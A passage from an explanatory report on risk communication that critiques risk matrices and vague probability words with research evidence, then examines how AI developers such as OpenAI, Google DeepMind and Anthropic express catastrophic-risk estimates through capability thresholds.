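The reversal happens partly because the loss scale ends at "above €10 billion", so B's €50 billion and C's €5 trillion both rank 5. C is also rarer, so any score that rises with the ranks must put it below B. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) called this flaw *range compression*, meaning that a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found the same problem when they reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices. JPT's magazine summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. A loss just above that gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout. AI developers who borrow an existing matrix are likely to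 have a similar problem, since almost every loss over California's $1 billion threshold would fall into the top two bands of the five-by-five matrix above.

The developer could extend the scale with bands for €10–100 billion, €100 billion–1 trillion and €1–10 trillion. C's loss would then rank 7, raising its score to 7. But C would still score below A (16) and B (15), because the multiplication is faulty too.

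### Arithmetic on ranks

Ranks show only an order, so their products have no defined meaning. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "low", yet multiplying looks reasonable once numbers replace the words. On the extended scale, A is 400 times as likely as C but has only 4 times its likelihood rank. C's loss is 2,500 times A's but has only 1.75 times its loss rank. The ranks shrink both differences, but they shrink the difference in loss, which should put C first, by far more.

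An analyst could avoid this by using a typical value from each band. With 11% and €3.2 billion for A, 2.2% and €32 billion for B, and 0.1% and €3.2 trillion for C, the products would be about €0.35 billion, €0.7 billion and €3.2 billion per year, which ranks the risks correctly. With the original open-ended band, however, B and C would share one loss value and C would again rank below B, so either fault alone is enough to misplace C.

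Multiplication is also only one of several rules in use, and the others give different results from the same ranks:

| Rule | A | B | C | Most serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 16 | 15 | 5 | A |
| Add | 8 | 8 | 6 | A and B tie |
| Add, with weights of 0.6 for loss and 0.4 for likelihood | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | B |
| Multiply, with 1 as the worst rank | 4 | 3 | 5 | B |

The weights come from a US Army matrix that Wall (2011) discusses in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*. Wall found no explanation for them. In the last row, the lowest score is the most serious. Five of the 30 oil and gas papers used scales like this, and in the other 25 the highest score was the most serious.

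The band edges are just as arbitrary. If the fourth likelihood band began at 1.5% instead of 5%, B would score 20 and overtake A, even though neither risk had changed. Thomas and his colleagues varied the band widths in a worked case and found that the ranking changed too, except when the consequence scores rose with severity. According to JPT, there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges, and many engineers use the ones in their company's documents.

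Describing a risk in more detail can lower its score. Suppose B consists of 20 different attack routes, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing the €50 billion loss. If the developer lists them separately, each route scores 5 and nothing in the matrix scores 15 any more, although the danger is the same. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a related limitation from the international standard on risk assessment, which is that users can't say how many low risks add up to a medium one.

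Cox found an error of this type in an earlier version of the US military matrix, as Krisper recounts. A machine that leaks one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week. A second machine leaks 10 pounds once a week, less than a fifth as much. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, which has no upper limit. But the matrix rates the severity of each leak separately, so the machine that loses less fuel gets a risk rating of "high" and the other gets "medium".

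The risk priority number has the same weakness. The brake hose in the earlier example scored 108, from multiplying 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection. Raising its severity by one point adds 12 to that score, while raising its occurrence by one point adds 54. The step in occurrence adds more than four times as much because the occurrence rating is lower, not because anyone decided it should matter more.

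Organisations still use the number despite knowing this. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) applied it to safety checks in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, while warning that it is "not reliably suited for prioritization". Krisper also objects that good detection lowers the number without making the harm less severe. This objection is weaker, because a defect that inspectors catch before sale doesn't harm any driver.

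Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, used numerical values like those found in standards to show that two failures with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. He mainly criticized a draft security standard for industrial control systems. The draft multiplied ranks for likelihood and impact, divided the product by an unjustified "tolerable" score of 4, and converted the result into a required level of protection. A threat that scored 8 needed level 1, while one that scored 9 needed level 2.

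### Cox's three conditions

Each cell of a matrix can carry a level or a colour instead of a score. Cox asked whether a careful choice of colours could make such a matrix agree with the underlying numbers. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his argument step by step.

Cox measures probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product. The cells are green for the lowest risks, red for the highest and yellow in between. If you join all the points that have the same risk, say 0.3, you get a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher probability must go with a lower severity. Cox then sets three conditions:

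1. *Weak consistency:* every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
2. *Betweenness:* nobody can move from green to red by raising probability and severity slightly, without passing through another colour.
3. *Consistent colouring:* equal risks get the same colour, as far as possible.

Weak consistency rules out many designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose both cells cover probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and the green one ends at a severity of 0.6, where the red one begins. A point in the green cell with probability 0.79 and severity 0.59 has a risk of 0.47, while a point in the red cell with 0.61 for both has a risk of 0.37. A red cell also can't lie in the bottom row or the left column, because probability or severity goes down to zero there. A severity of 0.9 with a probability of 0.001 gives a risk of 0.0009, far less than the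 0.01 in the middle of the green corner cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Betweenness rules out all two-by-two matrices, because they have no room for a buffer between the green and red corners. Cox can apply consistent colouring only in part, because curves of equal risk are sloped while cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so some cells always contain a mixture of higher and lower risks. He therefore requires consistency in the red and green cells and tolerates errors in the yellow ones.

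From the three conditions Cox proved that the left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and that the second column and second row can contain no red. With three colours and bands of equal width, this leaves one possible colouring for a three-by-three matrix, one for a four-by-four and two for a five-by-five. This is one of the two, as reproduced by Krisper:

| Probability | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
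|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Few working matrices look like this. Most of the 30 oil and gas papers broke the rules, and some red cells in their matrices represented less risk than some yellow ones. *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) gives an example from workplace safety. Its typical matrix rates a hazard with probability 0.1 and severity 0.5 as "medium", and one with probability 0.05 and severity 0.65 as "high". Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.05 for the first hazard and about 0.03 for the second, so the less risky hazard gets the higher rating.

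Even in a matrix that meets all of Cox's conditions, the colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other is green. According to Cox's abstract, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly selected pairs, for example less than 10%. Pickering and Cowley calculate the share for a five-by-five matrix with 3 red cells and 17 green ones as 3/25 × 17/25 = 8.2%.

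That product covers only the pairs in which the first risk is red and the second green. Including the opposite order doubles the share to 16.3%. A reader who compares the cells' positions can rank more pairs, because a risk in a higher band on both axes is certainly larger. If two risks are placed at random, one is in a higher band on both axes 32% of the time. The remaining pairs are unresolved, which is a less serious fault than ranking them wrongly, but anyone who treats yellow as worse than green will sometimes be wrong.

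### Which results depend on the axes?

Some of Cox's results apply to any matrix, because curves of equal risk slope downwards no matter how a designer stretches the axes. As a result, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, and no colouring can be perfect.

The colour templates are less general because they assume bands of equal width. Matrices for catastrophic risk usually have bands that grow by a factor of five or ten, and this changes which cells overlap. The percentages also assume that risks are spread evenly over the grid, with no link between probability and severity.

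The all-green bottom row depends on severity having a maximum. On Cox's scale, an event with a probability below 0.2 can't have a risk above 0.2, however severe it is. The invented matrix has no maximum loss. Its bottom right cell, which covers probabilities below 0.2% and losses above €10 billion, contains risk C, which has an expected loss of €2.5 billion per year. It would also contain a one in a billion chance of losing €20 billion, which has an expected loss of €20 per year. Red would overstate the €20 risk and green would understate C, so weak consistency permits only yellow. A developer would put an AI catastrophe that it considers very unlikely in this cell, where no colour can be informative.

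### When a matrix does worse than chance

More severe events tend to be rarer. Cox found that when probability and severity are negatively correlated in this way, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because a coin toss would rank the risks better.

His demonstration uses a two-by-two matrix divided at 0.5 on both axes. A risk is "high" if its probability and severity are both above 0.5, "low" if both are below and "medium" otherwise. In his example, probability always equals 0.75 minus severity.

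| Severity | Probability | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

On this line, every medium risk is below 0.125 and every low risk is above it. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of one medium and one low risk wrongly, while random guessing would rank half of them correctly on average. The invented risks follow the same pattern. C is the rarest and largest, A is the most frequent and smallest, and the multiplied scores put all three pairs in the wrong order.

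Cox chose his line to illustrate the problem, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many if not most uses of matrices, partly because organisations have already worked to make their worst hazards rare. They studied the problem using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, with Canadian estimates of frequency from 1987 to 1996. They rated each disease's severity from 10 to 100,000 and placed the infections in a matrix based on criteria from the UK's National Health Service. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order.

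The matrix nevertheless sorted the real infections correctly. Every infection it rated "medium" had a larger product of frequency and severity than any it rated "low". But range compression was severe, with products within "low" running from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four extra points in the gap between the common infections and the rare ones. The matrix rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as "medium", but rated TT virus, a real infection with an estimated risk of 10, as "low".

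The study shows that realistic data can produce reversals, but that strong negative correlation doesn't guarantee them. It covers only 12 infections, too few to show how common reversals are. Its benchmark is also questionable, because the researchers' severity scale gives Epstein–Barr virus, which is very common, 900 times the risk of HIV in donated blood. Many doctors would reject that order. Correcting it would require a different severity scale, and choosing one is a judgement about values. Wall argues that every matrix contains a hidden judgement of this kind. In his view, risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, and a matrix's colours are meaningless unless the decision-maker has set them.

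Multiplying the probabilities and losses of A, B and C gives the right order by expected loss, but the matrix loses that order when it converts the numbers into ranks. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who defends matrices, replies in *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023) that negative correlation is a challenge for every type of risk assessment. Rare disasters are hard to estimate by any method, but the probabilities and losses of A, B and C are exact, so that difficulty doesn't explain the matrix's error.

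### The case for matrices

The best argument for matrices is that they help people think and talk about risks, even if the final ranking is wrong. A matrix requires each person to judge likelihood and severity separately. Suppose one engineer rates a cyberattack "unlikely, severe" and another rates it "likely, moderate". They can see that they disagree about both and discuss why. If both had just written "high", they might not have noticed the disagreement. Despite their findings, Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices because building one can start a valuable discussion of what could go wrong and how well prepared the organisation is.

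Talbot notes that people use matrices for routine matters such as construction work, travel planning and lifting heavy objects, and that critics seldom suggest an alternative for these. A probabilistic model would cost too much to be worth commissioning for such decisions. He adds that competent assessors consult historical data, threat assessments and statistical analysis before they place a risk on the matrix, and decide how to spend money later, when they examine each risk in detail. On this view, Cox's warning that matrices can't allocate resources applies only to people who misuse them. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* likewise says the preferred practice is to treat red and green cells as indicators that assist a decision, though organisations often state them as clear-cut rules.

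Cox would accept some of this. His own abstract recommends using matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

Talbot is less convincing on resolution. He says an assessor with several hundred risks should combine them into 30 to 50, and that treating the top ten well usually takes care of the next 20. But someone first has to pick the ten, and a matrix that ranks C behind A could leave the most important risk out of them. He has a better answer to the finding that people avoid the ends of a scale. One analysis of information technology projects found that 75% of the scores on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Talbot says organisations have usually dealt with frequent disasters already and don't bother to record trivial risks, so most of the remaining risks belong in the middle. That may be true, but the scale still separates few of them.

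Matrices can also screen out minor risks with little effort, but this works in only part of the grid. A risk in the bottom left cell of the invented matrix, with a probability below 0.2% and a loss below €10 million, has an expected loss of at most €20,000 per year, so a developer can safely set it aside. The same reasoning fails in the bottom right cell, where the expected loss has no upper limit. A cut-off at a score of 6 would discard both cells, along with C. To screen risks with this matrix, a developer would have to analyse everything in the top loss band more closely, regardless of its likelihood rank.

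Pickering and Cowley also point out that assessors who know which score they want can adjust the likelihood or severity until they get it. They add that an organisation with numbers for probability and loss can rank its risks by multiplying them, without a matrix. The defence of matrices is therefore strongest where numbers are missing and the decision is easy to reverse, and decisions about potential catastrophes seldom meet both conditions.

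### How people read matrices

Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether readers understand a matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments with a total of 2,699 people in the UK. The matrices showed one or two imaginary flood risks and used the same likelihood bands as the invented matrix above. Participants first answered basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and then 18 harder ones, such as which of two flood defences had reduced the likelihood more. To answer the harder questions, they had to understand that each band stood for values about five times as large as those in the band before.

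In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Most could read off basic facts, with average scores of 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8. On the 18 harder questions, the averages were 7.6 for the standard matrix and 7.2 for the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the group shown the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, averaging 7.75, and the gain was tiny.

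The second experiment changed the labels on the axes. Some of its 1,273 participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones. The advantage remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels.

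The labels also helped readers of plain text. Text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, slightly more than the 10.3 for the standard matrix with the same labels and key. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the size of the steps, and little from the grid. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the same research group, the Winton Centre, reports 7 correct comparisons out of 18 for the usual design and 11 for the redesigned one, so readers still got more than a third wrong with the better design.

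The participants were members of the public, most of whom had never used a matrix, and they saw no more than two risks at a time. A matrix may have a greater advantage over text when it shows 20 risks, and regular users may read it better. Sutherland and colleagues also left the effect of coloured cells to future research. A later experiment, quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, found signs, though not consistently, that people choose a safety measure because it moves a risk across a colour boundary, even when another measure would help more.

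### Do matrices improve decisions?

Comprehension scores don't measure whether an organisation makes better decisions with a matrix. Cox found little research that rigorously tested this. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk management decisions and found none. They argue that anyone who recommends a method with known faults should have to prove that it does no harm.

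The evidence against matrices is also incomplete, because it consists mostly of proofs and worked examples. These show that errors are possible, but not how often they change what an organisation does. Ranking C wrongly does no damage if people discuss it anyway. Talbot points out that many highly successful organisations use matrices, but reports finding no evidence that links their use to an organisation's survival.

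## How precisely do words such as "low" and "unlikely" convey risk?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed because they had all accepted the phrase.

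A similar misunderstanding preceded the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

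### Fixed vocabularies

Kent and a colleague first tried to solve the problem by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but intelligence data were too inexact to justify such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five levels: "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. A 15% chance fell between the bottom two levels, so no phrase covered it.

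Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Offices kept using the same words to mean different things. Analysts of aerial photographs, for example, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

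US intelligence agencies now have an official vocabulary for likelihood, in a directive called ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a different scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

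| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

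American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a 40% chance, which the IPCC calls "about as likely as not". The probability ranges for the IPCC's terms also overlap, so a 0.5% chance counts as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". An author can therefore choose a more or less reassuring term without breaking the rules.

ICD 203 has a second set of terms for the same bands, in which "improbable" means 20–45%, whereas the US military's risk matrix uses the word for probabilities below one in a million. The two figures have different units of exposure, but a reader who confused them would be wrong by a factor of at least 200,000.

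The EU Code of Practice gives "probability: unlikely" as an example of an acceptable estimate but doesn't adopt any of these vocabularies. "Low", which AI developers also use in their risk reports, is even vaguer because it may not refer to probability alone. The IPCC uses "low" and "high" in its separate scale of confidence in a finding.

### How readers interpret the IPCC's terms

A fixed vocabulary works only if readers know and apply it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and used a slider to show the probability they thought the authors meant. They also gave the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

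One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. A third saw the IPCC's range next to the word in every sentence, such as "very unlikely (less than 10%)", and a fourth saw narrower ranges. The researchers compared the first two groups, whose sentences contained no numbers, with the last two.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, numbers in the text |
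|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The table helped only a little. For "very unlikely", 7.5% of the people with the table gave a range wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those without it. Putting numbers in the text helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. But even when the sentence itself gave a figure below 10%, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 17%.

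Part of that last error may come from the test sentences. One described it as very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, and a reader who missed the second negative would have answered with a high number. The researchers averaged each person's answers over three sentences, so two answers of 5% and one of 90% would come out at 33%. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Never Say “Not”* (2011) and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. Developers describing a rare catastrophe can hardly avoid negative words such as "unlikely" unless they use numbers.

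The main result held up in a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues), which collected responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses and says that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Adding numbers therefore helps, but most readers still interpret the terms differently from the IPCC.

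Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges for four of the terms from the meanings that American participants gave them. About 40% of British and Australian participants' answers fitted these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But ordinary readers use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does, so a definition that matches their usage gives less information about how rare an event is.

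These participants were members of the public, whereas risk estimates for AI go to specialists at a regulator. But professionals can also disagree, as Kent's board members did even after discussing the text together. Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) found that ear, nose and throat surgeons, like laypeople, varied considerably in how they interpreted the phrases that the surgeons used most often to describe surgical risks.

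### The effect of severity on probability words

People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the event it describes. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked participants what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrases, such as "slight chance", for conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. The answers depended partly on how common participants thought the condition was and partly on how serious it was. Participants read the same words as a higher probability when the condition was more serious. These influences can work against each other, since skin cancer is more serious than warts but also rarer.

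Writers may adjust their words for severity too. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) found that communicators and their audiences interpret such words differently, and that the interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that this could make the public underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Because the error may go either way, a regulator can't correct for severity by lowering every estimate a little.

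Experts also interpret probability words differently depending on how common the event is. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox gave professional weather forecasters statements about medical situations and gave students pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. People read words such as "possible" and "usually" as higher probabilities when the event was more common. Readers of an AI risk report have no agreed frequency of AI catastrophes, so someone who already expects disaster may read "unlikely" as 20%, while a sceptic may read it as one in a million.

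Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people numerical forecasts from experts and found that the context still affected how certain they felt. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people remembered a higher probability of catching malaria if their imagined trip was to Calcutta rather than Honolulu. But a number can be checked, and two readers who feel differently about a 2% chance can still use the same figure in a calculation.

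### How much accuracy do categories lose?

Words would lose information even if every reader knew the vocabulary perfectly, because each word covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

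The researchers scored the forecasters' percentages for accuracy, then rounded each one to the middle of a category and scored it again. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a hypothetical class of events that happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% will score about 0.020 on average. Rounding to the middle of one of three equal categories changes each of these forecasts to 16.7% and roughly doubles the average score to 0.041.

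The table shows how much the average scores worsened in the tournament data. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants in a given year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, medium and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 562% |

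Grouping estimates into seven well-chosen bands lost almost no information for most forecasters, but using only two or three lost a lot. The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Their median losses were lower, at 55% for three categories and 142% for two. The best forecasters still lost the most, so a coarse format removes the most information from the estimates that deserve the most attention.

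In the tournament, bundling the ICD 203 bands into "likely" and "unlikely" would have made the average score almost a third worse. This counts against a recommendation in The Cipher Brief, by a writer who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments, that analysts bundle the bands together because nobody can predict human behaviour so finely. The writer also says that very few of those assessments used the scale. The tournament's participants were volunteers rather than intelligence analysts, but their education and numerical skill didn't predict who benefited from finer distinctions, while practice and an hour of training did.

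Precision was less useful at the extremes. Rounding forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that band made the superforecasters' scores much worse, but it improved the median score for all forecasters by 0.5%. Many people who gave very low numbers had evidently been too confident. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, a claim that fits the superforecasters' results better than everyone else's.

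Nobody in this study communicated in words. The researchers assumed that a reader would interpret each category as its midpoint, but Budescu's participants often chose a value outside the category, so the real loss from using words is probably larger. The forecasts also concerned events on average only 76 days away, so they don't show how finely anyone can judge the risk of an AI catastrophe over several years.

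### Probabilities below 1%

Standard vocabularies are least informative about the low probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0% to 1%. ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, so an analyst using it would have no term for the likelihood of hypothetical risk C, which is 0.05% per year.

Suppose a developer calls a €5 trillion catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's sense. If the chance is 1 in 100 per year, the expected loss is €50 billion per year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is €50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for €1 billion per year would save 50 times its cost in the first case and a twentieth of its cost in the second. The developer's description is correct in both cases, so the regulator can't use it to decide whether to require the safeguard.

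The difficulty grows when a regulator combines several reports. Ten developers might each describe an independent risk of catastrophe as "exceptionally unlikely" this year. The chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens is 9.6% if each has a probability of 1 in 100, but only 0.01% if each has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Friedman's results don't show how much precision is worthwhile here, because differences between very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is 0.001% loses only about 0.0001 points on average, although their estimate of the expected loss is 1,000 times too high. The score penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever the stakes.

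A longer list of words could cover smaller probabilities. Aviation uses "extremely improbable" this way, but engineers can apply the phrase consistently because official guidance ties it to a number. Adding "extraordinarily unlikely" would do little to help readers who already confuse "unlikely" with "very unlikely".

### Words for severity

Words for severity vary just as much in meaning. In the US military's matrix, one death is enough for a "catastrophic" rating, while the top impact band in the UK's National Risk Register starts above 1,000 deaths. A developer who rates impact as "critical" without defining the word could mean harm at either level, or something much worse.

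A vague description of the harm can also affect how people read the probability. One of the IPCC sentences called it very unlikely that a system of Atlantic currents would undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. Budescu and his colleagues pointed out in 2009 that two readers may disagree about this sentence because they interpret either "very unlikely" or "large" and "abrupt" differently. Their participants also gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause, but the researchers' advice to define the event before giving its probability is still sound. For AI, "a cyberattack that cuts power to a million homes for a day" is a better subject for an estimate than "severe cyber harm".

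### The case for words

Budescu says people overwhelmingly prefer to use words because they seem more natural, and the surgeons in Harris's study preferred them too. Kent conceded that many readers are also more comfortable with a general impression than with exact odds. Ease of use is an advantage when an expert would otherwise say nothing, but the experiments show that familiar words can still be misunderstood. People are also willing to use numbers when asked, and about a quarter of the tournament's forecasts were not multiples of 5%. Adding a number in brackets improves understanding and keeps the word, so a preference for words is no reason to omit the number.

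A more serious argument is that numbers suggest knowledge the author doesn't have. The US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal terms in 2007 by saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The results for extreme forecasts partly support this concern, because some ordinary forecasters did better after rounding, but they support wide numerical ranges just as well. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower ranges themselves, which suggests that readers notice how much precision an author claims. An unsure author can write "0.01–1% per year". "Unlikely" conveys that uncertainty less clearly, because the reader doesn't know whether the vagueness comes from the evidence or from the language.

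Words also help authors who disagree sign the same text, which is partly why the IPCC chose verbal terms. The danger is that the agreed word hides the disagreement, as "serious possibility" did for Kent's board. The State Department would have learned far more from a range of 20–80%. Budescu and his colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations often differ more than the authors' opinions do, in which case the agreed word adds more uncertainty than it was meant to express.

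Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any estimate. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", without an adjective such as "serious" in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could judge. The IPCC similarly tells its authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, and to describe the evidence and how much experts agree instead. Such wording is more honest than an invented percentage, but the regulator can't use it to compare the risk with others.

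The argument is strongest for harms with no natural unit, such as the damage to fundamental rights that counts as a systemic risk under EU law. The experiments above tested words for probability, so they don't show that numbers would describe such harms better. A developer could still estimate the chance that a model wrongly denies benefits to more than 100,000 people in a year, but classing that outcome as a "moderate" or "critical" violation of their rights is a judgement about values.

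## How do AI developers state their risk estimates?

When AI developers publish material about catastrophic harm, they mostly describe what their models can do. They say far less about how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be, and when they do, they mostly use words such as "low".

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers specified safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones. For example, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

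Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Without countermeasures, a model at one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that its tests give some warning before a model reaches a critical level.

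OpenAI quantifies severity by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures set the scope of its framework and are not estimates of the harm that a particular model would cause. OpenAI does not attach a probability to them.

Models that cross the same threshold can pose very different risks. As an invented example, suppose ten people a year try to use a High model for a biological attack, and each would succeed one time in 50 with its help. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 18% per year. If safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts, the chance is about 0.2%, even though the model has the same ability and crosses the same threshold. The number of deaths is also unknown and depends on the pathogen and on how quickly health authorities respond.

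In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a developer who reports that a model has crossed a threshold has identified a hazard. This report is still useful, because a developer can test a model's abilities before release but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it.

The labels also don't show whether the developer has demonstrated that a model reached a level or only thinks it might have. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

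### A threshold and a rating for the same danger

Anthropic publishes both capability thresholds and statements of risk, so readers can compare them. The thresholds are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. The statements of risk are in separate Risk Reports, which take Anthropic's safeguards into account. The company expects to publish these reports every three to six months.

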